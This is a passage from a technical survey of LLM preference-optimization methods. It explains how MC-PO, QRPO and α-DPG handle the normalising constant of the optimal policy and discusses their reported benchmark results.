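To estimate the constant, they draw M responses from q and average exp(g) over these and y₀. Olmin, Lindqvist and colleagues (2024), in *On the connection between Noise-Contrastive Estimation and Contrastive Divergence*, call this conditional importance sampling and show that it is the same as ranking NCE. Apart from a fixed number, the loss becomes

−g(y₀) + log Σ_{i=0}^M exp(g(y_i))

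This is the "best of n" loss again. When M = 1, it is the DPO loss, −log σ(g(y₀) − g(y₁)), and the rejected response is the only sample from q.

The constant here, Z_θ(x), depends on the current policy and is different from the Z(x) of the optimal policy. If q is the reference policy and β = 1, p_θ is the policy itself and Z_θ(x) is exactly one, so there is nothing to estimate and maximum likelihood is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses. When β is below one, p_θ is proportional to π_ref^(1−β) π_θ^β. With β = 0.01, the value in their experiments, this blend stays close to the reference policy for much of training.

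A small β also makes this constant easier to estimate. If log(π_θ/π_ref) is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 across responses, g has a standard deviation of 1. By the variance formula for normal rewards, an estimate from five samples then has a typical error of 59 per cent, which is large but far smaller than the error in estimating Z(x) from five samples at such a small β.

The fit has an unintended optimum. When p_θ matches π*, g equals r/β plus a constant. The policy is then proportional to π_ref exp(r/β²), which equals π* only when β = 1. In the example with β = 0.5, the policy overshoots π*, producing C 95 per cent of the time instead of 66 per cent.

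### The MC-PO kernel

Contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002, approximates the gradient of log Z_θ instead of its value. That gradient is the average of ∇g(y) over p_θ, as the gradient identity shows. Contrastive divergence replaces this average with the result of a short chain of random steps that starts at the data point y₀. The rule for each step, called a kernel, must leave p_θ unchanged, so that a long enough chain would produce samples from it. Chen, Liu and colleagues build their method, MC-PO, on this kernel:

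1. Take a prompt and its preferred response y₀, and draw L candidates from q.
2. Compute exp(g(y_i)) for y₀ and every candidate under the current policy, and divide each by the total to get weights that add up to one.
3. Draw one response at random, using the weights as probabilities.

The chain could continue from the drawn response, but MC-PO stops after one step and uses that response as the rejected one in the DPO loss. It draws only from the rejected responses in the dataset. Scoring these candidates requires no gradients, so training takes only about 30 per cent longer than with DPO.

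If three candidates have log-ratios log(π_θ/π_ref) of 50, 0 and −50, their probabilities of selection with β = 0.01 are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. With β = 0.1, the first would be selected more than 99 per cent of the time. All log-ratios are zero when training starts, so MC-PO begins by picking candidates at random, like the DPO baseline in the experiments.

Olmin and colleagues prove that ranking NCE is one step of contrastive divergence with this kernel if one averages over the possible draws instead of using a single draw. A single draw saves memory because the gradient then involves only two responses, but it adds noise.

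MC-PO also departs from this equivalence by using the weights twice. A response with a high g is more likely to be drawn, and the DPO loss then weights its gradient by σ(g(y₁) − g(y₀)), which also increases with the response's g. Contrastive divergence would give the drawn response a weight of one. If there are many candidates, the upward and downward pushes balance when the preferred responses are distributed as q exp(2g), so the fitted rewards are half as large as they should be. This has the same effect on the policy as doubling β, so tuning β could correct it.

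### Why hard negatives should help

A hard negative is a response to which the current policy assigns a high probability relative to the reference policy. The exact gradient averages over p_θ, where such responses are common. Negatives with very low rewards contribute little to this average, and a model can learn to score them low long before its other scores are correct. Singh and colleagues warn that training then stalls, because the classifier already assigns the real response a probability close to 1, so the gradient nearly vanishes.

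Olmin and colleagues give a stronger argument. If the M negatives come from p_θ itself and the loss corrects for this, the expected gradient is exactly M/(M + 1) times the maximum likelihood gradient. With one negative, the expected gradient is half as long as the maximum likelihood gradient but points in the same direction. In a test with five-dimensional normal distributions, training converged fastest when the negatives came from the current model. It was slower with negatives from the true data distribution, which earlier work on NCE had recommended.

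Chen, Liu and colleagues also point out that DPO's gradient is larger when the rejected response has the higher reward. However, a larger gradient isn't necessarily more accurate, and a higher learning rate would also produce larger steps.

The researchers compared MC-PO with variants that always choose the candidate with the highest or lowest weight. The lowest-weight variant performed worst and varied most between runs. With all five candidates, the highest-weight variant did about as well as MC-PO. Both got worse as they removed the better-ranked candidates, which reduced the number of candidates as well as their quality.

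Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found little benefit from better rejected responses. They paired the best response to each UltraFeedback prompt with rejected responses of four quality levels, as judged by a reward model. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score was 36.5 per cent with the worst rejected responses and 33.6 with the best. Improving the preferred response while keeping the worst response as the rejected one raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. These results suggest that the choice of rejected responses matters less than the choice of preferred responses. They don't directly contradict MC-PO, because a response can have a high reward-model score without a high log-ratio.

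### The online version and its condition

In the online version, OnMC-PO, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, and a judge picks the best as y₀. Chen, Liu and colleagues justify this by proving that the gradient of the estimated log Z_θ is unbiased if y₀ comes from p_θ and the other responses come from q.

To prove this, let Ẑ be the average of exp(g) over all M + 1 responses. If one response, in a random position, comes from p_θ and the rest come from q, a given list is Ẑ/Z_θ times as likely as if all came from q. The Ẑ in this factor cancels the denominator of ∇ log Ẑ = ∇Ẑ/Ẑ, so the expected value of ∇ log Ẑ is the average of ∇Ẑ under q divided by Z_θ, which is ∇ log Z_θ.

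In the example with β = 1, let g equal the true rewards, so that p_θ is π* and log Z rises with C's reward at a rate of 0.343, as before. An estimate from one reference sample rises at an average rate of 0.1, because it depends on C's reward only when that sample is C. An estimate from a pair, with one response from p_θ and one from the reference policy, rises at an average rate of 0.343.

If y₀ comes from p_θ, however, the average of −∇g(y₀) is the negative of the average gradient of log Z_θ, so the two parts of the loss gradient cancel on average and there is no training signal. OnMC-PO learns because the judge selects the best response, so y₀ is no longer a sample from p_θ. Even before selection, the responses come from π_θ, which differs from p_θ unless β = 1 and q is the reference policy. Chen, Liu and colleagues say that their result explains the advantage of online methods, but it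 holds exactly only when there is no training signal. Olmin and colleagues present the same result more cautiously, as a reason to expect less bias as the model approaches the data distribution.

Their result for negatives from p_θ avoids this problem because it holds wherever y₀ comes from. Pan and colleagues studied a related case in which the preferred responses stay fixed and the current policy generates the rejected ones. They proved that DPO then approximates fine-tuning on the preferred responses, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. On UltraFeedback, this form of online DPO scored 37.6 per cent on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 per cent for fine-tuning alone.

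### Results for MC-PO

For two models that had only learned to imitate good answers, Chen, Liu and colleagues used Nectar, which has seven ranked responses per prompt from various language models. They took the top response as the preferred one and discarded the second to reduce noise, which left five candidates for the rejected response. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they took only the prompts from UltraFeedback. The model wrote six responses to each, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct picked the best. DPO and the other baselines used one randomly chosen candidate as the rejected response.

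They tried seven learning rates for every method and trained each setting with three random seeds. Mistral-Large-Instruct-2407 judged the answers against GPT-4's. The table gives raw win rates in per cent, with the standard deviation across seeds. CPO here is a version of SimPO with an extra term that raises the likelihood of the preferred response.

| Method | Mistral-7B-SFT, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B-SFT, Arena-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, Arena-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Arena-Hard |
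|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.07 ± 6.81 | 42.01 ± 11.88 | 33.74 ± 2.51 | 60.25 ± 2.12 | 64.22 ± 1.01 | 75.88 ± 0.79 |
| SimPO | 18.62 ± 2.64 | 48.26 ± 3.90 | 33.71 ± 1.41 | 60.69 ± 1.01 | 54.28 ± 1.48 | 73.36 ± 1.38 |
| CPO | 24.27 ± 0.39 | 49.66 ± 0.34 | 29.10 ± 1.01 | 55.25 ± 0.60 | 65.28 ± 0.54 | 77.92 ± 1.78 |
| NCA | 17.30 ± 0.37 | 39.88 ± 0.80 | 20.46 ± 0.36 | 53.36 ± 1.25 | 58.04 ± 0.42 | 72.40 ± 0.23 |
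| MC-PO | 30.86 ± 0.91 | 52.75 ± 2.00 | 35.84 ± 0.31 | 63.77 ± 0.81 | 66.90 ± 0.74 | 76.71 ± 0.24 |
| OnMC-PO | 30.52 ± 0.24 | 52.90 ± 0.53 | 39.70 ± 0.29 | 64.21 ± 0.59 | 72.63 ± 0.21 | 77.71 ± 0.85 |

MC-PO beats every offline baseline in five of the six columns. In the sixth, Arena-Hard with the Instruct model, CPO scores highest, slightly ahead of OnMC-PO.

MC-PO has higher average scores than DPO, but its lead is somewhat uncertain. On Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, it leads by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval 2, with a standard error of about 1.5, and by 3.5 points on Arena-Hard, with a standard error of about 1.3. On Mistral, DPO's results vary so much between seeds that three runs are too few to establish the size of the gap. MC-PO's most consistent advantage on the Nectar data is that its results vary less.

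The baselines may also have been at a disadvantage. Chen, Liu and colleagues set β to 0.01 for every method and gave SimPO and CPO a margin of 10. With these settings, the logistic part of both losses is nearly linear, so it gives every pair nearly the same weight in the gradient, however well the policy already separates the two responses.

With the Instruct model, OnMC-PO scored 72.63 on AlpacaEval 2, 5.7 points above MC-PO, but it brought no clear gain on Mistral. Online DPO with random negatives also scored 72.63, so the gain with the Instruct model seems to come from fresh responses rather than from the kernel. On Arena-Hard, OnMC-PO led online DPO by 77.71 to 73.28, but online DPO is a weak baseline there because it did worse than offline DPO.

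### More negatives and injected noise

On Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, Chen, Liu and colleagues also compared random selection (ranking NCE) with the MC-PO kernel for one to three negatives per preferred response.

| Benchmark and selection | 1 negative | 2 negatives | 3 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, random | 33.74 | 33.73 | 34.36 |
| AlpacaEval 2, MC-PO | 35.84 | 36.73 | 37.40 |
| Arena-Hard, random | 60.25 | 61.53 | 61.16 |
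| Arena-Hard, MC-PO | 63.77 | 64.53 | 66.16 |

More random samples should give a better estimate of the constant, but they hardly improve the scores. The MC-PO scores rise with each added negative, which supports using the kernel. Ranking NCE on all five candidates would be a further comparison, since the kernel's draw only approximates the weighted average over them. Training ordinary DPO on the preferred response paired with each candidate took four times as long and scored 34.18 and 59.62.

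Another test added a corrupted copy of the preferred response, with two tokens swapped, to each list of candidates. DPO scored only 1.08 on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.17 on Arena-Hard when it always used this copy as the rejected response. DPO with a randomly selected rejected response scored 23.62 and 50.51, and MC-PO scored 28.98 and 58.09. Both did worse than on clean data, but MC-PO lost fewer points.

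Chen, Liu and colleagues attribute this to MC-PO choosing negatives that are hard because of their meaning instead of near-copies. But the kernel does not measure meaning. A copy of the preferred response with two tokens swapped should have nearly the same log-ratio as the preferred response, so their weights rise and fall together. MC-PO would avoid the copy if training lowered the likelihood of both responses, as DPO often does, but would select it more often if training raised both.

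### Whether a rejected response is a sample from the proposal

The maximum likelihood argument treats a rejected response as an ordinary sample from q. But a response usually counts as rejected because someone preferred another one. Suppose that, in the example, both responses in each pair come from the reference policy and an annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model:

| Response | Reference policy | Preferred | Rejected |
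|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.471 | 0.729 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.369 | 0.231 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.160 | 0.040 |

The best response, C, makes up 10 per cent of the reference policy's output but only 4 per cent of the rejected responses. The average of exp(r) over rejected responses is 1.65, well below the true constant of 2.15, and collecting more rejected responses would not correct this underestimate.

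DPO still recovers the right rewards from these pairs, because the annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The maximum likelihood argument gives the same loss but assumes that y₀ is drawn from π* and y₁ independently from q. Human choices don't satisfy these assumptions, because the annotator compares the two responses directly. If a developer shuffled the pairs so that each preferred response was paired with a rejected response from another pair, the fitted gap between C and A would shrink from 2 to 1.81.

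When preferred and rejected responses are independent, the fitted reward is the log of the ratio of their probabilities, as Pukdee and colleagues showed. Pan and colleagues derive the policy that DPO then produces, which is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) [π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x)]^(1/β)

where π_w and π_l are the distributions of preferred and rejected responses. The source of the rejected responses therefore affects the policy. In Nectar, they come from other language models, and MC-PO's candidates exclude the two best responses to each prompt. The fitted reward measures what distinguishes top-ranked responses from the others, and training applies this contrast to a reference policy that wrote none of them. The experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is closer to the theory, because the reference policy wrote all the candidates, but MC-PO's gains over the best baseline were smaller there. Chen, Liu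 and colleagues suggest that the candidates were too similar.

Other methods model rejected responses with a separate distribution. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) assumes that the reference policy is a mixture of the preferred and rejected distributions, which lets a developer estimate the necessary ratio from the two sets of responses. This assumption holds exactly in the table, where the reference probabilities are the averages of the other two columns, but it generally fails when other models wrote the responses. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) also models the two sets separately. Both methods are designed to reproduce the distribution of preferred responses, so in the example they would produce C 16 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent under π*.

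The speech experiments by Vu and colleagues come close to noise contrastive estimation, because the preferred responses were human recordings and the rejected ones were samples from the starting model. Under Pan and colleagues' formula, DPO with β = 1 would reproduce the distribution of the recordings. Lower values would raise the ratio of the two distributions to a power of 10 at β = 0.1 and 100 at β = 0.01. When Vu and colleagues lowered β from 0.1 to 0.01, the share of misheard words after DPO rose from 4.59 to 29.78 per cent. This increase is consistent with the predicted overshoot, although they tested only two values of β in this setting.

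## Rewards that make the constant known exactly: QRPO

Matrenok and colleagues presented Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) at NeurIPS in 2025. QRPO changes the reward so that a short formula gives the normalising constant, whereas noise contrastive methods cancel the constant or estimate it from a handful of responses. It learns from one scored response at a time and needs no pairs.

### From rewards to quantiles

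Z(x) is a sum over responses, but all responses with the same reward r have the same factor exp(r/β). Adding up their reference probabilities first gives

Z(x) = Σ_r P_ref(r|x) exp(r/β)

where P_ref(r|x) is the probability that a response from the reference policy has reward r. A developer who knew this distribution could calculate Z(x) directly, as in the earlier example with normally distributed rewards. But the distribution differs from prompt to prompt, and assuming the wrong one could cause large errors.

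QRPO gets round this by replacing each reward with its quantile:

q(x, y) = the probability that r(x, y′) ≤ r(x, y) when the reference policy writes y′

A response with a quantile of 0.9 scores at least as high as 90 per cent of the reference policy's responses. If rewards are continuous, so that ties never happen, these quantiles have a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, whatever the original rewards looked like. To see why, take any level a between 0 and 1. A response has a quantile of at most a when its reward is among the lowest fraction a of rewards, and that happens with probability a. The constant is therefore

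Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

and it is the same for every prompt.

### Regression to an absolute target

Once Z is known, there is no need to cancel it as DPO does, because the optimal policy satisfies

β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = q(x, y) − β log Z

for each response separately. QRPO trains the log-ratio reward g(y) to match the right-hand side by minimising the average of

(q(x, y) − β log Z − g(y))²

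The training responses can come from any source, including other models.

An absolute target also constrains responses that are missing from the data. In the example where annotators never saw C, the DPO loss fixed only the ratio between the probabilities of A and B. If a developer knew the constant, 2.154, and the rewards of A and B, regression would fix the probabilities of A and B at 0.279 and 0.379, leaving 0.343 for C. With many unseen responses, regression would fix only their total probability.

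In QRPO, exp(g/β) also averages one over the reference policy's responses, so an actual policy can reach the targets. The targets in NCA and f-RPO don't always meet this condition.

### An example with β = 0.1

When β = 0.1, Z is 0.1 × (e^10 − 1), or about 2,200, and log Z is about 7.70. The targets are:

| Quantile | Target for g | Optimal probability ÷ reference probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.770 | 0.0005 |
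| 0.5 | −0.270 | 0.067 |
| 0.77 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.130 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.230 | 10.0 |

The probability of a median response should fall to about 7 per cent of its value under the reference policy. Only the top 23 per cent of the reference policy's responses should become more likely, and they make up 90 per cent of the optimal policy's output.

The optimal policy can make even the best response only about 1/β times as likely as it is under the reference policy, or about ten times when β = 0.1. If the reference policy writes a response once in a million tries, the optimal policy writes it at most about once in 100,000. In the earlier example, where one response in 1,000 was good, the original rewards raised good responses to 96 per cent of the output. If those responses were just the top thousandth of a continuous range, QRPO would raise them to 1 per cent.

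The optimal policy therefore stays close to the reference policy, with a KL divergence of 1.3, compared with 50 for standard normal rewards at the same β. Matrenok and colleagues describe the result as roughly a best-of-N policy, which samples N responses and keeps the best, with N = 1/β + 1, or 11 here. The limit also helps when a reward model mistakenly gives a rare response an enormous score, because training can raise that response's probability at most tenfold.

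A smaller β loosens the limit but makes fewer responses rise:

| β | β log Z | Share of reference responses that should rise | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.770 | 23% | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 0.954 | 4.6% | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 0.993 | 0.7% | 1,000 times |
| 0.0003 | 0.998 | 0.2% | 3,333 times |

This gives a simple explanation of why preferred responses can become less likely during training. In one dataset, the preferred responses had an average quantile of about 0.91 and the rejected ones about 0.45. With β = 0.1, where the threshold is 0.77, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as expected. With β of 0.01 or less, both became less likely.

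Developers can also loosen the limit by training in rounds, with each new policy becoming the next reference policy. Matrenok and colleagues prove that if the reward stays fixed, N rounds at β give the same optimum as one round at β/N. Quantiles, however, change with the reference policy. If developers recompute them each round, two rounds at β = 0.1 can raise a response's probability up to 100-fold, compared with 20-fold for one round at β = 0.05.

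### What quantiles leave out

Quantiles keep the order of the rewards but discard the size of the differences, so Sun and colleagues' claim that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly is true of QRPO. Stretching the rewards has no effect, and β means the same thing for every prompt and every reward model.

The drawback is that QRPO treats trivial and important differences between responses alike. The median response may be nearly as good as the best on one prompt and dangerously wrong on another, but with β = 0.1, both should fall to 7 per cent of their reference probability.

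Matrenok and colleagues reply that developers can reshape the quantile with a function f. The constant is still a one-dimensional integral,

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(f(t)/β) dt

which a computer can evaluate once for each β. They give closed forms for several functions, including:

| f(t) | Z | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| t | β(exp(1/β) − 1) | Uniform rewards |
| log t | β/(β + 1) | Exactly the best-of-N policy |
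| Inverse of the standard normal distribution function | exp(1/(2β²)) | Normal rewards |

These functions can give more weight to the very best responses, but they don't recover the lost information, because f is the same for every prompt. Undoing the quantile exactly would take a different f for each prompt, and finding it would mean estimating the original reward distribution again. The logarithm is also infinite at 0, and the inverse normal function is infinite at both 0 and 1, values that often occur when a developer estimates quantiles from a few responses.

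The choice of f matters less when β is small. Matrenok and colleagues prove that a broad class of increasing functions then leads to nearly the same policy, once β is adjusted for each function's slope at 1. Even at β = 0.1, the KL divergence between the optimal policies for t and log t is only 0.035. In preliminary experiments, log t did slightly worse than the plain quantile, which they used for their main results. They leave a fuller comparison to future work.

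### The cost of reference responses

QRPO requires estimating quantiles instead of Z. Before training, the developer samples n responses to each prompt from the reference policy and scores them. The estimated quantile of a training response is the share of these samples that score no higher than it does. Matrenok and colleagues used one reference response per prompt for about 98,000 prompts, three for about 61,000 and twenty for about 2,600 programming problems. The sampling is easy to spread over many machines, and the developer can reuse the responses as training data.

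Quantiles are much easier to estimate than the original constant. The standard error of a quantile q estimated from n reference responses is √(q(1 − q)/n), which is 0.16 for a median response when n = 10. At β = 0.1, this causes an error of 1.6 in the target log-probability. With normal rewards, estimating Z directly from 1,000 responses gave an error of about 24.

However, the constant is exact only when the quantiles are exact. With one reference response, the estimated quantile is always 0 or 1, and at β = 0.1 the target probabilities then add up to about 5 instead of 1. The sum is 2.6 with three reference responses and 1.2 with twenty. Because the estimates are right on average, a network that smooths over similar prompts can cancel much of this noise, but one that memorises each target can't.

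Matrenok and colleagues varied n while training a Llama model for chat. When the reference policy had written the training responses, performance rose steadily with n. When a stronger model had written them, one to three reference responses were enough, because most training responses beat nearly all the reference responses. With β = 0.1, training on the reference policy's own responses worked better even when n was fairly small and stayed ahead as n grew. With β = 0.003, the stronger model's responses gave the best results overall.

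### Rewards with few possible values

The formula doesn't hold when responses can have tied rewards. For example, if a response can only pass or fail, and a share p of the reference policy's responses pass, every pass has quantile 1 and every failure has quantile 1 − p. For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues suggest estimating the probability of each value from samples and computing Z as a sum over the values.

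This gives the correct constant but shrinks the reward gap between passing and failing from 1 to p, so training multiplies the odds of passing by exp(p/β). At β = 0.1, this factor is 148 for a prompt the reference policy solves half the time, 2.7 for one it solves a tenth of the time and 1.01 for one it solves once in 1,000 tries. The original pass-or-fail reward would multiply the odds by 22,026 in every case. QRPO in this form therefore learns least on the hardest prompts. Matrenok and colleagues derive the discrete version for completeness and leave testing it to future work.

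### Comparison with DPO, SimPO and REBEL

The natural comparison is with *REBEL*, whose name is short for reinforcement learning via regressing relative rewards. It also minimises a squared error, but for the difference between two responses:

(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − [g(y₁) − g(y₂)])²

The constant cancels in REBEL as it does in DPO, but REBEL uses the size of the reward difference, while DPO uses only which response was preferred. The original algorithm repeats this regression on fresh data, whereas Matrenok and colleagues used a single round with a fixed reference policy. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) develops versions of REBEL for reward differences that contain random errors.

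For the chat experiments, Matrenok and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained by supervised fine-tuning on the Tülu 3 dataset. They used prompts from UltraFeedback and from Magpie-Air, whose responses come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The reward model ArmoRM supplied the scores for QRPO and REBEL and, in most settings, the preference labels for DPO and SimPO.

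Each method had the same search budget of three learning rates, three values of β and six ways of preparing the data. The data settings used either the dataset's responses or the starting model's own, with or without extra imitation of the preferred responses. Including nine runs on programming problems, there were 225 trained models per method. Matrenok and colleagues chose the best model on one set of prompts and reported results on another. The table gives percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the length-controlled score followed by the raw score.

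| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1 / 10.8 | 18.1 / 10.8 | 27.6 / 21.6 | 27.2 / 21.4 |
| DPO | 47.7 / 53.7 | 39.4 / 34.3 | 42.1 / 49.8 | 38.8 / 39.0 |
| SimPO | 49.2 / 49.6 | 47.0 / 39.2 | 44.0 / 49.9 | 38.8 / 34.8 |
| REBEL | 46.3 / 45.5 | 39.5 / 37.8 | 40.7 / 46.5 | 31.5 / 35.5 |
| QRPO | 50.6 / 56.5 | 49.8 / 65.6 | 44.4 / 46.6 | 38.8 / 36.7 |

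QRPO has the best length-controlled score in three columns and ties for the best in the fourth. Its lead over the best baseline is at most 2.8 points and is almost zero on Mistral. Matrenok and colleagues trained each setting only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. In all four columns, DPO or SimPO had a slightly higher average ArmoRM reward than QRPO on the test prompts before correction for length.

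These results are weak evidence that knowing the constant exactly is useful. On Magpie-Air, the best QRPO models used β = 0.0003 and one reference response. Each training response therefore had a quantile of 0 or 1, and the target for g was −0.998 if it lost to the reference response and 0.002 if it won. Replacing the exact value of β log Z with 1 would change these targets by only 0.002. At the start, training pushes about 400 times as hard on a losing response as on a winning one. With these settings, training mostly lowers the probability of losing responses and relies on the network to move that probability to better ones. Matrenok and colleagues saw rapid improvement followed by sharp decline in such runs, and they recommend a larger β for models that must do many different tasks.

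### Length bias

Matrenok and colleagues also tested whether the trained policies favoured long answers. For the best Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, they compared each answer's log-ratio reward with its length relative to the reference policy's answers to the same prompt. Longer answers had higher log-ratio rewards under DPO and SimPO, but there was little such trend under QRPO and REBEL. The trend was just as strong for SimPO as for DPO, even though SimPO's answers were shorter on average.

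The known constant can't explain this, since REBEL doesn't use one. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that ArmoRM's scores, which its developers had adjusted to reduce length bias, lose this adjustment when they are reduced to choices between two responses. But QRPO's labels in this experiment were also binary, because it used a single reference response. Comparing each response with a typical one, instead of with the other response in the pair, may matter more than using a finer scale.

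### Programming problems

Scores are a more natural fit for code, where the reward is the share of test cases a program passes. Matrenok and colleagues used about 2,600 LeetCode problems for training. They first trained the Llama model to imitate correct solutions, then had it write 20 programs per problem. QRPO and REBEL used the pass rates, and the other methods used ten random pairs of programs per problem.

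| Method | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9% |
| Imitation of correct solutions | 18.8% |
| SimPO | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 26.1% |
| DPO | 30.2% |
| QRPO | 32.7% |

QRPO's lead of 2.5 points is uncertain because the test set had only about 114 problems, and on the equally large set used to choose the models, DPO scored 31.7 per cent and QRPO 31.6. REBEL uses the full differences in pass rate but still did worse than DPO, which suggests that losing this information is not DPO's main weakness.

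Matrenok and colleagues treat pass rates as continuous, although many programs may have the same pass rate. If a fifth of the sampled programs for some problem pass every test, they all have a quantile of 1. At β = 0.01, the value that worked best here, the true constant for that problem is about 20 times the value the formula gives.

### Applying QRPO to human choices

A preference pair shows which of two responses a person preferred, but QRPO requires a response's rank among the reference policy's responses. The simplest solution is to train a reward model on the pairs and use its scores. This brings back the Bradley-Terry assumptions, though only the order of the fitted rewards affects the result.

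*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open Swiss language models, points out that QRPO can also use human rankings or a language model's judgements. To use people's choices directly, a developer would ask people to compare each training response with new responses from the reference policy. If the reference policy generated both responses in a pair, that pair already provides one such comparison for each response.

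But people disagree and make mistakes, so the average result of these comparisons is a win rate, not a quantile. Win rates cluster closer to 0.5 than quantiles do. If annotators chose at random, every win rate would be 0.5, and the constant at β = 0.1 would be e^5, or about 148, instead of about 2,200. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) allows win rates as the training signal, but its general formula again contains an unknown constant for each prompt.

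### Use in the Apertus models

The Apertus developers used QRPO to train models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, with ten reference responses per prompt. A reward model scored responses on ordinary topics. For controversial topics, a language model rated how well each response followed a charter based on Swiss constitutional values. In their tests, QRPO and DPO gave similar results on the smaller model, and QRPO did better on the larger one.

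They also divided β by the number of tokens in the response, which improved both methods. With β = 5, their setting, a 50-token response can become at most 10 times as likely, and a 500-token response at most 100 times as likely. They recomputed Z for each length, but the targets form a proper probability distribution only if quantiles are uniform among responses of each length. If longer responses tend to score higher, the target probabilities add up to more than one.

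The next generation of these models uses DPO. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes training the 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of responses that it generates during training. The larger model trains first on a fixed dataset and then on pairs it generates itself. The prompts, the judge and the source of the responses also changed, so the switch does not isolate the effect of replacing QRPO with DPO.

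## Measuring or learning the constant during training: distribution matching

QRPO changes the reward so that a formula gives the constant. Distribution matching leaves the constant unknown at the start and measures or learns it while the policy trains. A developer first fixes a target distribution,

p(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) w(x, y) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) w(x, y)

and the weight w is never negative. The developer then trains the policy towards p. If w = exp(r/β), the target is the optimal policy π*. Training compares the policy's probabilities with the target's, and these contain Z(x), so it needs the constant or a stand-in.

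Most of the recent tests of this approach use mathematics problems with checkable answers, not human preferences. The training methods also apply to preferences because the algebra is the same for any weight. But the constant may be harder to estimate, because exponentiated rewards can be enormous, whereas a checker gives weights of 0 or 1.

### A target that filters out wrong answers

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) set w to 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The target then contains only the reference policy's correct responses, in their original proportions. Suppose the reference policy gives one proof of a theorem 20 per cent of the time, a second proof 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise fails. Then Z is 0.25, and the target gives the first proof 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent. Of all distributions that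 produce only correct responses, the target has the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy.

As β approaches zero, π* for a pass-or-fail reward approaches the same target. In this example, π* already fails only 0.014 per cent of the time at β = 0.1. But policies trained with reinforcement learning are often much less varied than the target. Kruszewski and colleagues blame the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ p), which this training minimises and which penalises wrong answers severely but missing answers only mildly. A policy that always gives the first proof has a reverse KL divergence of 0.22 from the target. Its forward KL divergence, KL(p ‖ π), is infinite because it never gives the second proof.

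The α-divergences form a range between these two extremes. For α between 0 and 1,

D_α(π, p) = [1 − Σ_y π(y|x)^α p(y|x)^(1−α)] / [α(1 − α)]

This approaches the forward KL divergence as α approaches 0 and the reverse KL divergence as α approaches 1. Kruszewski and colleagues give an example with three responses. The first and third are correct, and the target distribution assigns each a probability of one half.

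| Policy | Share correct | α near 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 3.47 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.33 |
| 0.01, 0.10, 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.67 | 1.05 | 1.78 |

With α near 0, the first policy is closest to the target because it gives both correct answers equally often. At α = 0.9, it is furthest from the target because it is wrong a third of the time. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the divergence splits into a penalty for wrong answers and a term that depends on the proportions among correct ones. As α approaches 1, the penalty grows without limit, and training amounts to maximising the share of correct answers.

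### The α-DPG update

The algorithm comes from distributional policy gradient (DPG), a 2019 method that minimises the forward KL divergence to a fixed target. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) extended DPG to any f-divergence. Kruszewski and colleagues apply this extension to α-divergences and call the result α-DPG.

In each step, the current policy writes several responses to a problem, and a checker marks them. Each response gets the pseudo-reward

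min{ [p(y|x)/π_θ(y|x)]^(1−α) − 1, 10 }

From each response's pseudo-reward, the algorithm subtracts the average pseudo-reward of the other responses to the same problem, then raises or lowers the response's log-probability in proportion to the difference. The cap of 10 keeps rare large ratios from dominating. Without it, training is unstable when α is about 0.5 or less.

Suppose the policy now gives the first proof 90 per cent of the time and the second 5 per cent, and fails the other 5 per cent. At α = 0, the pseudo-rewards are −0.11 for the first proof, 3 for the second and −1 for a failure, so the update moves probability to the second proof. At α = 0.999, the pseudo-rewards are almost zero for both proofs and still −1 for a failure, so the update depends little on which correct proof the policy gives.

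### Why four samples are enough

With pass-or-fail weights, Z(x) is the reference policy's pass rate, a. An estimate of a from n reference responses has a typical relative error of √((1 − a)/(an)). At a pass rate of 25 per cent, the error is 87 per cent with 4 responses and 15 per cent with 128.

Kruszewski and colleagues compared these two sample sizes. One version of α-DPG estimated the constant from the four responses per problem that training generates anyway, and the other used 128 reference responses collected beforehand. The larger sample brought no clear advantage, so they used four responses for their main results.

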